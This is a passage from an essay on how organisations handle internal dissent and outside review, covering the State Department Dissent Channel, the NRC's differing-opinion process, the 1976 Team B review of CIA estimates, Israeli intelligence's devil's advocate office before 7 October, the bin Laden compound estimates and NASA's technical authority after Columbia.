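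The surrounding rules have changed more. *Office of the Secretary of State* (2025), another chapter of the State Department's manual, used to describe the Policy Planning Staff and the Open Forum, which manage and monitor the channel. In April 2025, notes that the sections are "under review" replaced those descriptions, and the notes were still there in May 2026. An officer can no longer use the chapter to find out who will handle her message. The entry for the Grievance Board, which vindicated Purcell, has the same note. The notes don't prove that the offices have stopped working, and the board's authority comes from a law that the department can't rewrite.

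The department has also dropped the principle that similar offences should receive similar penalties. This will make it harder for dissenters to argue that a penalty for a minor offence was really punishment for their dissent.

It isn't possible to say whether people are using the channel less, because the published counts stop in 2017 and the USAID protest shows only that some staff were still willing to write in early 2025. A yearly total would help Congress judge whether the channel still works, and the department could publish one without revealing any author or subject.

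### A stronger model at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives dissenters more procedural rights than the State Department does. An employee who can't settle a disagreement informally can file a "differing professional opinion." A senior manager then appoints a panel, normally of three people who had no part in the disputed decision, and picks one of them from a list the employee supplies. The panel and the employee agree on a statement of the issues, and the panel investigates and writes a report. The manager must then issue a written decision with reasons. An employee who still disagrees can appeal to the agency's top staff official or, for some offices, to the commissioners. The agency publishes a short summary, and the employee can ask it to release the full file.

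An employee who files a Dissent Channel message receives a reply from the secretary of state's Policy Planning Staff, and the process usually ends there. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, people who were not involved in the original dispute must review the argument, and an official must sign a decision that a more senior official can overturn.

Dissenters can still lose. Michael Peck had been the commission's senior inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California. In 2013 he argued that the plant should shut down until its owner could show that the equipment would withstand earthquakes on nearby faults that geologists had recently reassessed. The panel rejected his case, and his dissent leaked to the press before his appeal was over. He lost the appeal in September 2014, and the plant kept running. But the people who rejected his argument had to explain in writing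 why they thought the plant was safe, and the agency released the file, so outside engineers could check the reasoning.

A better procedure for judging dissent doesn't remove the fear of expressing it. The panel members and the manager still work for the agency, and their careers may depend on the same people as the dissenter's. In 2018 an internal study found that some employees who had used the commission's formal procedures believed they had suffered for it.

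The nuclear procedure also suits disagreements about facts and forecasts better than disagreements about what risks to accept. A panel could have estimated how long Kabul would hold out and how many people could leave by then, but it could not have settled whether the United States ought to bomb Syria, because that depended on how much risk and bloodshed a president would accept. Many objections that staff might raise under an AI company's reporting policy are factual, such as a claim that a safety test missed something. Urgent cases would need a much faster version, though, since Peck waited more than a year for a final answer and Kabul fell within five weeks of the embassy's warning.

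## Team B: the 1976 outside review of CIA estimates

Everyone who judged Michael Peck's warning about Diablo Canyon worked for the nuclear regulator. In the American government's most famous trial of outside review, by contrast, a group of outsiders studied the secret evidence on Soviet nuclear forces in 1976. The group, soon known as Team B, argued that the CIA and the other intelligence agencies were underestimating the threat.

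The outside review targeted the annual National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Soviet intercontinental forces. An NIE is the intelligence agencies' joint written judgement on a major question, and this one could affect tens of billions of dollars in defence spending.

### How the exercise came about

The pressure for a review came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent citizens that included the physicist Edward Teller and the future secretary of state George Shultz. The board already believed that the NIEs understated Soviet progress, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). On 8 August 1975 its chairman, George Anderson, handed President Ford a letter proposing a "competitive analysis". That morning Henry Kissinger, the national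 security adviser, had told Ford that the board was "overdoing the strategic estimate a bit, but they could be improved", as the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis* records.

William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, ran the CIA and was responsible for the NIEs. With the unanimous support of the other agency chiefs, he suggested that the board first read the estimate the agencies were then preparing. He also defended the last two estimates, worrying in *Briefing Notes, Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Conflict Through the Mid-1980s* (Colby, 1975) that Ford might get "a very erroneous impression" of their accuracy and seriousness.

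Asking critics to read the new estimate first was reasonable, but it only postponed the dispute. Teller and two other board members read it and found weaknesses, and in April 1976 the board repeated its request. By then George H. W. Bush, the future president, had replaced Colby. One of Bush's officials, George Carver, drafted a letter of ground rules for the board to sign and send back to the CIA. On 26 May Carver asked Bush for permission to pass on the draft, and Bush wrote "let her fly!! OK" on Carver's note.

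The CIA therefore helped write the rules of its own review. The choice of reviewers mattered more, and the board had more influence over it because its members took an active part in the selection.

### Three panels

The outsiders formed three panels. One asked whether low-flying American bombers could get through Soviet air defences, and another asked how accurate Soviet missiles were. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, asked what the Soviet leaders wanted from their nuclear forces. "Team B" usually means this third panel.

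The first two panels had narrower questions, but their evidence was not much firmer. The minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) cover a joint session on 9 September. Roland Herbst, from the accuracy panel, said his group thought Soviet guidance instruments were better than the NIE's estimate, although the group had no data on guidance quality in two of the newest missiles. Jim Drake, from the air defence panel, thought the defences could cut an attacking bomber force to 10% or 15% of its original size. He and his colleague Charles Lerch said they had more data than they had time to evaluate.

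Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states openly that the members of Pipes's panel were "deliberately selected" from analysts known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The members included two retired generals, Daniel Graham and John Vogt. The advisers included Paul Nitze, a veteran of arms negotiations with Moscow, and Paul Wolfowitz, then a young official at the government's arms control agency. When the National Institute for Public Policy published sympathetic excerpts from the report in 2025, it cut the sentence about the selection, which readers need to judge the rest.

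At their first meeting, on 18 August, the members agreed to write a "lawyer's brief" and that the NIE rested on unwarranted assumptions, such as the belief that the Soviet military effort was basically defensive. Their full set of documents would not be ready until the following Monday. They had therefore settled much of their criticism before examining the evidence together, though some of them already knew the estimates well. Graham, for example, had run the Pentagon's intelligence agency.

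A week later Pipes said the panel's first task was to reinterpret the data to see whether a different estimate was possible and, if so, to make the strongest case it could for one. The panel also considered sending its draft for comment to Teller and John Foster, two of the board members who had pressed for the review.

The members argued among themselves. Graham said that the Soviet Union was building forces to fight a war, with deterrence as a bonus. Vogt replied that the Soviet Union would rather avoid war and wanted forces so strong that the United States would hesitate to use nuclear weapons. But both men thought the NIE understated the Soviet threat, and nobody on the panel was assigned to ask whether it might already overstate it.

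The agencies' analysts, or Team A, had started work on the 1976 NIE before the outsiders arrived, and the estimate covered many more subjects than the panels did. The two sides wrote separately, with only occasional contact, and confronted each other at three formal meetings once the panels had drafts.

### What the objectives panel argued

Team B mainly accused CIA analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders would behave as American leaders would in their place. It argued that satellites and listening devices could show how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but not why it wanted them. Analysts needed some idea of Soviet aims to interpret the numbers, and if they didn't work one out openly, they would end up assuming that Soviet aims matched America's.

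Americans generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide and thought nuclear weapons were useful only as a threat. According to Team B, the NIEs therefore assumed that Soviet leaders wanted enough weapons to deter an attack and would then prefer to spend the money on living standards. Team B thought Soviet military writing contradicted this, because it treated war as a tool of politics, even in the nuclear age, and discussed how to win a nuclear war. On this reading, missiles, diplomacy, trade and foreign communist parties were part of a single grand strategy whose final aim was Soviet domination of the world.

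Team B concluded that Soviet leaders wanted as much nuclear superiority as they could get. It thought those leaders might expect to have enough within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly, and it warned of a possible earlier threat, peaking between 1980 and 1983.

Civil defence shows both the strength and the weakness of this reasoning. The Soviet Union was building shelters and burying command posts. An analyst who assumes that nobody can survive a nuclear war will dismiss the shelters as pointless, and Team B was right to object to that. It then treated the shelters as evidence that the Soviet Union meant to fight and win, but a government that feared an American attack would also build them. Team B gave this explanation little weight because it considered the Russian outlook "confident and aggressive rather than anxious and defensive".

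The United States also aimed missiles at Soviet forces and kept bunkers for its leaders. A Soviet panel using Team B's method could have concluded that the United States was preparing to win a nuclear war. Team B needed evidence that would distinguish Soviet aggression from Soviet fear, which weapons and shelters mostly don't provide.

The agencies' own staff took the criticism seriously. The CIA's draft assessment *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (February 1977) criticised Team B's alternative view as "asserted, not documented", but after checking estimates back to 1960, it upheld the charge of mirror-imaging. The NIEs had forecast that the Soviet Union would settle for rough equality in missiles, although Soviet writings available at the time showed that its military had rejected the necessary doctrine in the mid-1960s. The assessment also found reasonable support for only about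 half of the judgements about the balance between American and Soviet forces in several recent estimates.

It rejected another of Team B's charges, that analysts had sometimes played down the Soviet build-up in the NIEs because of its implications for arms talks. It said that in the late 1960s the analysts had ordinary analytical reasons for expecting the missile programme to stop, such as the age of the missiles and competition from other programmes. They had little data to test these theories.

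Four days later another official replied that he would have signed Team B's report. His memo was also released by the CIA as *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977). He had written most of the Air Force dissents that Team B praised. He admitted that the report was thinly documented, but suspected that the team had run out of time. It had been given at most twelve weeks, which was little time to work out what the Soviet Union wanted.

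### The Senate's verdict and its dissenters

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated the exercise and reported in February 1978. It thought outside review of the NIEs was legitimate and that the agencies should use outside experts more. It found the two technical panels the most rewarding, because both sides had listened and the outsiders had contributed constructively. It found that Pipes's panel had also made some useful technical criticisms, but that there had been little exchange between the two sides on the broader questions.

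The committee blamed this mainly on the choice of members. It found that the panel represented only one part of the range of expert opinion, so its composition had predetermined the outcome. The panel had also been loosely supervised. It had spent much of its effort attacking old NIEs, although the board and the CIA had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the new one.

The agencies also made mistakes. They sent fairly junior specialists to debate well-known and articulate opponents, which put the analysts at a disadvantage whatever the merits of their case. The 1976 NIE also contained too little about Soviet objectives to be useful. An agency that wants an outside review to test its reasoning should send the people who can best defend that reasoning and authorize them to concede points.

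Leaks damaged the exercise further, because the subjects of a review find it much harder to admit that critics have a point once the dispute is public. The New York Times ran a story on 26 December 1976. The committee rejected a press claim that Team B had turned the NIE "around 180 degrees", but couldn't establish who had leaked. The CIA minutes of 2 December show that Pipes wanted as many people as possible to read the report and even raised the possibility of using the Freedom of Information Act to release it. Wolfowitz feared that selective leaks would distort the report and discredit the panel. Neither remark identifies the leaker, but both show that the panel was already thinking about a public audience.

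Gary Hart, a Democrat and one of three senators who added their own views, went further than the committee and called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for an attempt to force a bleaker estimate. He pointed out that the NIE process already allowed dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people on Team A than the CIA did. He argued that the outsiders had discouraged balanced estimates by intimidating the people who wrote them. The board had called the NIEs deficient because it disagreed with them, which was good evidence for his claim about its motives. His claim of intimidation is harder to reconcile with the agencies' own assessment, which criticised both sides two months after the exercise ended.

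Daniel Patrick Moynihan, another Democrat, made the best reply to the committee. He argued that the exercise was meant to find out why the NIEs had gone wrong, so it made sense to pick people who disagreed with them. A similar panel in 1962 on the "missile gap", the large Soviet lead in missiles that many American officials had wrongly feared, would naturally have been made up of people who had doubted the gap all along. He added that anyone who disliked a panel's findings, including the agencies it criticised, would call it biased.

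Malcolm Wallop, a Republican, complained that for years the NIEs had confined dissent to small footnotes. He also objected that the committee had judged the quality of the two sides' work while refusing to say which side was right. He said an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy.

Moynihan's defence works for a panel whose job is to find weaknesses. A panel of people who broadly agreed with the NIE would probably have largely repeated it. Team B's members also believed what they were saying, so they were authentic dissenters, not devil's advocates. But Moynihan's argument gives no reason to be impressed when such a panel concludes that the NIE is too optimistic. He himself proposed a fairer test, which was how well each line of argument had predicted and explained events. He thought the NIEs had failed it by 1978.

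### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast or judgement | Made by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union does not aim to match the American number of intercontinental missiles and bombers | NIE, 1964 | It had more land-based intercontinental missiles by about 1970 |
| It has little chance of finding and tracking American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years | NIE, 1975 | No sign that it succeeded |
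| It will have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | Team B | It had about 235 in 1984 |
| It plans to deploy the SS-20, a mobile medium-range missile, on a large scale | Team B | It deployed about 400 launchers |
| The civilian economy is unlikely to hold back its strategic forces | Team B | Weapons purchases barely grew for several years after 1976, by the CIA's later reckoning |
| Its missile guidance is better than the NIE says | Accuracy panel | By 1985 the CIA thought it had overrated the accuracy of one of the main missiles |

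The accuracy panel's record is a reason to treat the Senate committee's praise with caution. The panel's discussions with the agencies were constructive, but constructive discussions can still make an estimate worse, especially when nobody has data on the main question.

Team B's error about the Backfire also affected its argument about the bomber's purpose. The Soviet Union had just over 20 Backfires in operational units in late 1976, so it would have needed to build about 65 a year to reach 500 by early 1984. It actually built closer to 30 a year. According to Team B, the Soviet Union was also producing large numbers of another bomber, the Fencer, which could reach most important targets in Western Europe. Team B argued that 500 Backfires and all the Fencers would be too many for Europe and China alone, which suggested that the Backfires were partly meant for the United States. With fewer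 than half as many Backfires, this argument is much weaker. Team B had acknowledged some evidence against it, including the shortage of tanker aircraft to refuel the bombers on the way.

The most notorious part of Team B's report concerns submarine detection. The Soviet Union was spending heavily on ways to detect submarines without sound, but American intelligence had seen no such system in service. Team B found this "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one. In fairness to Team B, the report said only that this "could be" the implication, and its firmest conclusion was that the chance of Soviet success was above zero.

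Even as a suggestion, though, the inference is backwards. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the Soviet Union has deployed such a system, and that American intelligence would spot a real one half the time. If it sees nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. If the Soviet Union could hide the system perfectly, the chance would stay at 10%. The heavy spending was a good reason to start with a higher figure, but the lack of any visible result could not be a reason to raise it further. The CIA assessment also found that the NIEs' judgements on this subject came from analysis, not from an assumption that Soviet engineers thought like American ones.

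Team B's claims about Soviet intentions are harder to check than its claims about bombers. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 fits its warning that Moscow would take more risks. But in the early 1980s, when Team B thought the threat might peak, Soviet intelligence was searching for signs that NATO was about to launch a surprise nuclear attack, which doesn't suggest that Moscow felt confident. Former Soviet officers interviewed after the Cold War said their commanders had planned for nuclear war in detail but expected it to be a catastrophe. Team B was probably right that Soviet planners had not adopted American ideas about deterrence, and wrong about how eager Soviet leaders were to exploit an advantage.

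The NIEs' record in the 1960s looks poor. By Team B's account, the number of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers in service tripled in two years while analysts kept explaining why the build-up would soon level off. Wallop listed their excuses, first that the Soviet Union would not try to match the United States, then that it would not far surpass it, and then that it would not seek decisive superiority.

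By the time Team B met, however, the estimates had begun to err in the other direction. *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces*, the CIA's April 1989 review of its record, found that the estimates from 1974 to 1986 had consistently overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise these forces. Team B was therefore demanding a more alarming estimate when the NIEs already overstated the pace of modernisation.

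One explanation is that the estimators were overcorrecting for their underestimates in the 1960s. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* gives another explanation, that analysts sometimes leaned towards the most plausible bad case because they thought an underestimate could lead to disaster while an overestimate would only waste money. That is a defensible policy for a government buying weapons, but readers of an estimate need to know about it. Otherwise the Pentagon adds a safety margin to a figure that already includes one, and people lose track of the original figure.

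At the panels' joint meeting in September 1976, a participant whose name the CIA has redacted repeated his belief that the estimates moved in cycles, with overestimation followed by underestimation. Team B's report described only persistent underestimation. Its review of past NIEs began in 1962, so it left out the most famous overestimate, the missile gap, which had just been disproved. Whatever the reason for choosing that date, a longer history would have given readers much more cause to doubt that the next error would also be an underestimate.

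### What a one-sided panel is worth

Suppose a president thinks there is a 50% chance that the Soviet threat is greater than estimated in the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). She can appoint a one-sided panel, whose members already think the threat is greater, or a mixed panel, whose members hold a range of views. The one-sided panel has a 95% chance of reporting a greater threat if the threat is greater, and a 90% chance if it isn't. For the mixed panel, the chances are 80% and 30%.

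| Panel | Her estimate if it reports a greater threat | Her estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 51% | 33% |
| Mixed | 73% | 22% |

The first figure is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 0.51. She learns almost nothing from the one-sided panel's alarm, because the panel would probably have raised it even if there were nothing to report. The mixed panel's alarm raises her estimate to 73%, because that panel would usually have raised no alarm if there were nothing to report. She would learn more from the one-sided panel if it agreed with the NIE, but on these numbers it does so less than 8% of the time.

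The panel's verdict was uninformative because the organisers knew roughly what its members believed when they chose them. That doesn't make the members dishonest or poor analysts. Wallop was annoyed by the suggestion that Pipes and his colleagues had written to order, and they may well have believed everything they wrote.

The panel can still supply arguments that other people can check without trusting it. For example, the agencies' staff checked Team B's charge of mirror-imaging against the old estimates and the Soviet writings, and found it largely true on evidence that didn't depend on the panel members' views.

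Even arguments that pass such a check need some care, because a one-sided panel chooses which ones to submit. Suppose a president thinks there is a 50% chance that the Soviet threat is greater than stated in the NIE. There are ten Soviet programmes to examine, and each has a 60% chance of looking alarming if the threat is greater and a 30% chance if it isn't. If she picks one programme at random and it looks alarming, her estimate should rise to 67%. But if the panel looks through all ten and shows her one alarming case, her estimate should barely rise, because the panel could almost certainly have found such a case either way. She needs to know how all ten look. If the programmes are independent of one another, her estimate should rise to 87% if six look alarming and fall to 14% if only three do.

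Team B wrote papers on ten subjects and concluded in each that the NIEs had played down the Soviet effort. It had picked those subjects because it thought the NIEs had underestimated them. The panel acknowledged that its coverage was selective and warned readers not to take its silence on other subjects as agreement with the NIEs. This approach is acceptable for arguing one side, but anyone judging the estimates would also need to hear the other.

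Team A couldn't fill that role because it had to produce an official estimate that agencies with very different views could accept. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought it wrong to cast its members as doves. The committee proposed making future panels broadly representative. Wallop feared that this would produce more of the hedged consensus he disliked. He wanted separate teams, each making the best case it could from the evidence.

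Both a mixed panel and opposed teams could work. The panel has to let its members record their disagreements, or it may settle on a bland compromise. The teams need somebody to check their claims and decide between them, and in 1976 nobody clearly had that job.

Some of Team B's recommendations would have helped. In the CIA file, the team proposes that each major estimate include a review of the previous two to ten years of forecasts, written by analysts who hadn't made them. It also suggests bringing in an outside team with new members periodically, perhaps every two years at first. Changing the members would do little good if the organisers always chose people with the same opinion. In 1976 they could have appointed a second panel to argue, correctly, that the Soviet Union was modernising its forces more slowly than the NIE expected.

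## Permanent red teams and independent reviewers in intelligence and engineering

Team B disbanded after delivering its report, so its members never had to explain why the Soviet Union built fewer Backfire bombers than they had predicted. The staff of a permanent office are still there when a forecast proves wrong, and can be asked to explain it. They also start each review with security clearances, access to drafts and some memory of earlier mistakes.

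Keeping a permanent team of critics has its own drawbacks. The critics work for the organisation they criticise, and their next promotion may depend on somebody whose analysis they have just challenged. Their colleagues also get used to frequent objections and can ignore them more easily than a warning from outsiders.

### The office the CIA never created

The Arab attack on Israel in October 1973 surprised both Israeli and American intelligence. By the end of the month, William Colby had told Henry Kissinger that the agencies had to build "an automatic challenge" to the consensus into their analysis, according to Marchio's *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis* (2023). Colby's staff predicted that everyone would support the idea but disagree about the details.

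Daniel Graham, later a member of Team B, had one of his staff play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts and asked how to make the role permanent. A November 1974 study set out options ranging from a single temporary challenger to a new office as big as the one that oversaw the National Intelligence Estimates. It was based mainly on interviews with current and former managers of the work that the critic would attack. Most of them opposed a permanent critic and, according to the study, were readiest to accept the versions least likely to have any effect.

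Some of their objections were good. They thought a person playing a role would drift towards extreme positions. One senior officer asked what a policymaker was supposed to do with a contrary view that the agencies had no reason to believe. Richard Shryock, who had led the inquiry into the 1973 failure, replied that the critic should help the analysts rather than brief policymakers. He wanted somebody who did not share the analysts' preconceptions and did not read all the incoming intelligence. Keeping the critic away from policymakers would spare them some confusion, but it would also let the analysts ignore the critic without anyone else finding out.

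By February 1975 the proposal had shrunk to having a senior officer act as devil's advocate only when an estimate was unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do great damage if wrong. The last condition is the most useful, because a closed group's worst mistakes may not seem controversial to anyone in it. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

The CIA created a standing "Red Cell" within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its papers are labelled as meant to provoke thought, not to give an authoritative judgement. The label clarifies what policymakers should do with the papers, but a busy policymaker can also take it as permission to do nothing.

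### Israel's devil's advocate before 7 October

After the 1973 war, Israel's military intelligence directorate created a small department to check the quality of its research and argue the opposite of its assessments. People call it *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more likely". Yossi Kuperwasser, who once ran the directorate's research division, described it in a 2007 paper for the Brookings Institution as an office of experienced officers whose memos went straight to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers.

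The office has been right about important things. During the 2006 Lebanon war, a missile hit an Israeli ship and killed four people. The crew had not switched on the ship's anti-missile system, because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had such missiles. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devils advocacy and cyber security*, the devil's advocate had argued from existing reports that Hezbollah had them.

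On 7 October 2023 Hamas, which ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took roughly 250 hostage. Israeli military intelligence had believed that Hamas did not want a large war. NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025) reports that the army's own inquiry later called this a "fundamental misunderstanding" that went back many years.

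The head of the devil's advocate office says he challenged this belief four times in the weeks before the attack. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* cites a letter he wrote that December, which Israel's Channel 12 obtained. According to the letter, he sent notes on 21 and 26 September and made the same case in a speech at the directorate's annual strategic assessment on 26 September and at a weekly debate the next day, attended by the head of military intelligence. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was recovering.

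He says the notes went to all the decision-makers in the army and the government. That doesn't show they read them, and nobody seems to have changed anything as a result.

Two specialists who later studied the failure knew of no such challenge. Kuperwasser, in *The Perfect Storm*, a chapter in a Hebrew book about the attack, writes that it is not known whether the office disagreed with the researchers about Gaza, and that if it did, it influenced nobody. Bar-Joseph (2025), in *Between Two Failures*, a chapter in the same book, writes that as far as anyone knows, only a few junior staff questioned the idea that Hamas was deterred.

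The officer had an obvious interest in claiming that he had warned everyone. But he named dates and meetings that many colleagues could check, so he probably did warn them. The warnings may have been too general for anyone to remember them as a forecast of what happened. The headline of Channel 12's report quotes him as having imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts", which is far less than thousands of fighters crossing the border.

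Other people had much more specific evidence. Israel already had Hamas's plan for a mass assault, which it called "Jericho Wall". A sergeant in the signals intelligence unit, known publicly as V, warned that Hamas had rehearsed the plan, and a lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded imaginary to him. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) also describes a border lookout whose commander threatened her with a court martial if she kept talking "nonsense". The devil's advocate had a reason why Hamas might act soon and access to the people at the top, while V and the lookouts had evidence that Hamas was preparing but no such access. This looks like a hidden profile spread across an army, and no published account shows anyone combining that reason with the evidence.

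The directorate had a good opportunity to do so about two weeks before the attack, when the general in charge of the south asked it to re-examine its view of Hamas. According to Kuperwasser, the head of the research division's own Palestinian section did the review, rather than the devil's advocate office, and found no reason to change the assessment. Early on 7 October, the army's chief of staff ordered another look at the evidence, this time a sceptical one. Hanauer and Connell call it the first known request of this kind about Gaza from a senior officer.

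They also report that by 2023 the office consisted of one civilian and a few reservists. That is hardly enough people to question assessments of Iran, Hezbollah, the West Bank and Gaza, let alone go through the raw reports from the border. But they doubt that a bigger staff would have changed any minds.

Kuperwasser says the office lost influence because its readers realised that it did not necessarily believe what it wrote. This problem is worse for a permanent office than for someone who plays devil's advocate in one meeting. If the office has to argue against every assessment, readers learn as little from its objections as they did from Team B's alarm. It would do better to object only when it has real doubts. Suppose 10 of the directorate's 100 major assessments are wrong, and the office challenges 7 of those and 18 of the 90 sound ones. A challenged assessment would then have a 28% chance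 of being wrong (7 in 25), compared with 10% for all assessments.

Most of the office's objections would still be mistaken, and a general who remembered only that would wrongly stop reading them. A 28% chance of having misjudged an enemy is well worth a week of somebody's time. The office could help by stating on each paper whether it believes the argument or is only testing it.

Israel's other safeguards had decayed too. After 1973, any analyst who disagreed with the official view was supposed to circulate a "different opinion" paper. Kuperwasser says that analysts hardly ever did so, and that nobody did so about Gaza before the attack. V sent her warnings to a short list of people, whereas a formal paper would have gone to senior officers and obliged them to respond. At least five separate bodies also had some responsibility for warning of an attack from Gaza, but they worked from similar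 information with similar methods and all made the same mistake.

There seems to have been more open disagreement before the office existed. Bar-Joseph describes several section heads who told their colleagues in 1973 that war was coming, although the head of military intelligence left their views out when he briefed ministers. He concludes that nobody in the research division spoke up in 2023, and he quotes the army's finding that its research culture lacked criticism, doubt and debate. Perhaps a professional doubter makes other people feel that doubting is not their job. *Devil's Advocate*, a Hebrew history of the office by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, takes the opposite view, that people naturally defend their own ideas, so there will be no culture of criticism without an institution for it. Israel had the office for almost fifty years and still lost its culture of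 criticism, so such an institution is not sufficient, though it may be necessary.

The 2023 failure had causes besides the reception of one office's memos. Bar-Joseph thinks it was basically a failure of collection, because Israel had no concrete information that Hamas had decided to carry out its plan. Politics also mattered. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that political leaders' priorities determine whether they question, discount or ignore the warnings they receive, and Israel's leaders were more worried about Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank.

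The Israeli army's inquiry found, among other things, a lack of critical internal review (Center for Israel Education, 2025). A committee under a retired general then reviewed 25 of the army's internal investigations over five months and found structural and cultural failures that went back years, Ynetnews reports. The former heads of intelligence, operations and the southern command had already resigned from active service, and the army also removed them from the reserves, according to DW.

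### Different probabilities for the same house

Independent review went better for American officials in 2011, when they had to decide whether Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The evidence was a courier who had worked for him, a household that burned its rubbish and avoided the telephone, and a tall man who walked in the garden but never left. Nobody had photographed or recorded bin Laden there.

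President Obama heard very different estimates of the probability that Osama bin Laden was in the compound. In the best-known accounts, the leader of the CIA team that had found the compound was about 95% sure, other analysts said 80%, and Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, said 60%. Shortly before the raid, a team at the National Counterterrorism Center that had taken no part in the search spent a couple of days looking for flaws in the case, and its lowest estimate was 40%. Obama remarked that it was basically a coin toss.

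If all four estimates come from the same evidence, the sensible starting point is their average, about 69%, so he had no need to fall back on 50%. Treating them as four separate pieces of evidence would be a bad mistake, because it would count the evidence about the courier four times. Someone who did so, starting from even odds, would multiply 19 to 1 by 4 to 1, then by 3 to 2 and 2 to 3, and end up almost 99% sure.

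By contrast, Israeli officers received at least five signs the night before the Hamas attack, including the activation of dozens of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. They explained each one away, mostly because similar things had happened before. Suppose the signs were independent and each was twice as likely if an attack was coming as if it wasn't. One sign would raise a 1% chance of attack only to 2%, but all five would raise it to 24%, because each sign doubles the odds. Separate opinions about the same signs mostly don't multiply the odds in this way.

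The reasons the estimates differed matter as well as their average. Morell had lived through the CIA's false claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war, and he told Obama that the circumstantial case for those weapons had been stronger than the case for bin Laden. He disputed no facts about the compound but trusted this kind of evidence less than his colleagues did, which was a good reason to check how often such cases had been right. The outside team's low estimate should be discounted somewhat, because its members had orders to look for weaknesses. A different explanation that fitted all the facts would have been more useful than the team's percentages.

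The disagreement also matters only if it affects the decision. If a successful raid is worth 100 points and raiding the wrong house loses 40, the raid is worthwhile at any probability above 29% that the house is the right one, so it is worthwhile even by the most sceptical reviewer's estimate. If raiding the wrong house loses 150, the probability has to exceed 60%, and Obama should spend his time on the argument between Morell and the others.

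Bin Laden was there, but this single result justifies only a modest shift in trust from the outside reviewers to the team leader. Someone who said 95% gave the true outcome 2.4 times the probability that someone who said 40% did, which is too small a difference to show that the leader was a good judge and the reviewers were poor ones.

### A critic with a veto at NASA

The Israeli office could write to anyone but had no power to stop anything. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, investigators wanted NASA to have engineers with that power.

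A piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's wing during its launch in January 2003. The shuttle broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which NASA had usable pictures, and managers had begun to see foam loss as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, some engineers wanted images of the wing but never got them.

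The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam strike for the loss of the shuttle. The shuttle programme could waive its own technical requirements while under pressure to meet its schedule and budget, and the safety staff meant to check the programme depended on it for much of their funding. The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would set the technical requirements, be the only body able to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and independently confirm that the shuttle was ready to launch.

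Suppose engineers have approved a valve for ten flights and the programme wants to use it for an eleventh. Under the old system, the manager who would have to explain a delay could help approve the exception. Under the board's system, he would need a signature from an engineer who loses nothing if the launch is delayed. He could not overlook a missing signature the way he could leave a critical memo unread.

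NASA first gave this power to its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior specialists. In 2006 the agency moved to a system based on its field centres. The chief engineer on each programme works beside the programme manager but answers to the centre's engineering organisation, and safety and astronaut health have similar reporting lines. Disputes can go up to NASA's administrator. This system is less independent than the board wanted, because a centre's director also wants the centre's programmes to survive, but an engineer who works with the programme every day is more likely to hear about a problem early.

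In the summer of 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety refused to endorse the launch of the shuttle Discovery because they thought the fuel tank could shed dangerous pieces of foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not contest the decision further, partly because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely. Griffin, who was responsible for the schedule, still had the final say, but he had to make the decision openly, knowing that two senior officials had put their objections on record.

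In 2009 NASA delayed a shuttle launch by about a month because some engineers were not satisfied that the shuttle's hydrogen valves were safe. One had broken on an earlier flight, and NASA held three readiness reviews before launching. In 2024 NASA also decided to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule back from the space station without its two astronauts, after several thrusters had failed on the way up. Boeing had argued that the capsule was safe, and it landed without serious trouble.

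That landing is very weak evidence that Boeing was right. If the return carried a 2% risk of killing the crew, NASA was probably wise to avoid it, yet the empty capsule still had a 98% chance of landing safely. A justified precaution will therefore usually look unnecessary afterward.

The shuttle's later record is hard to interpret for the same reason. The shuttle had two fatal accidents in its first 113 flights, the second being Columbia, and none in the 22 flights that followed. At the earlier accident rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about two in three. NASA had also redesigned the tank, begun inspecting shuttles in orbit and prepared rescue missions, so any improvement can't be credited to the technical authority alone.

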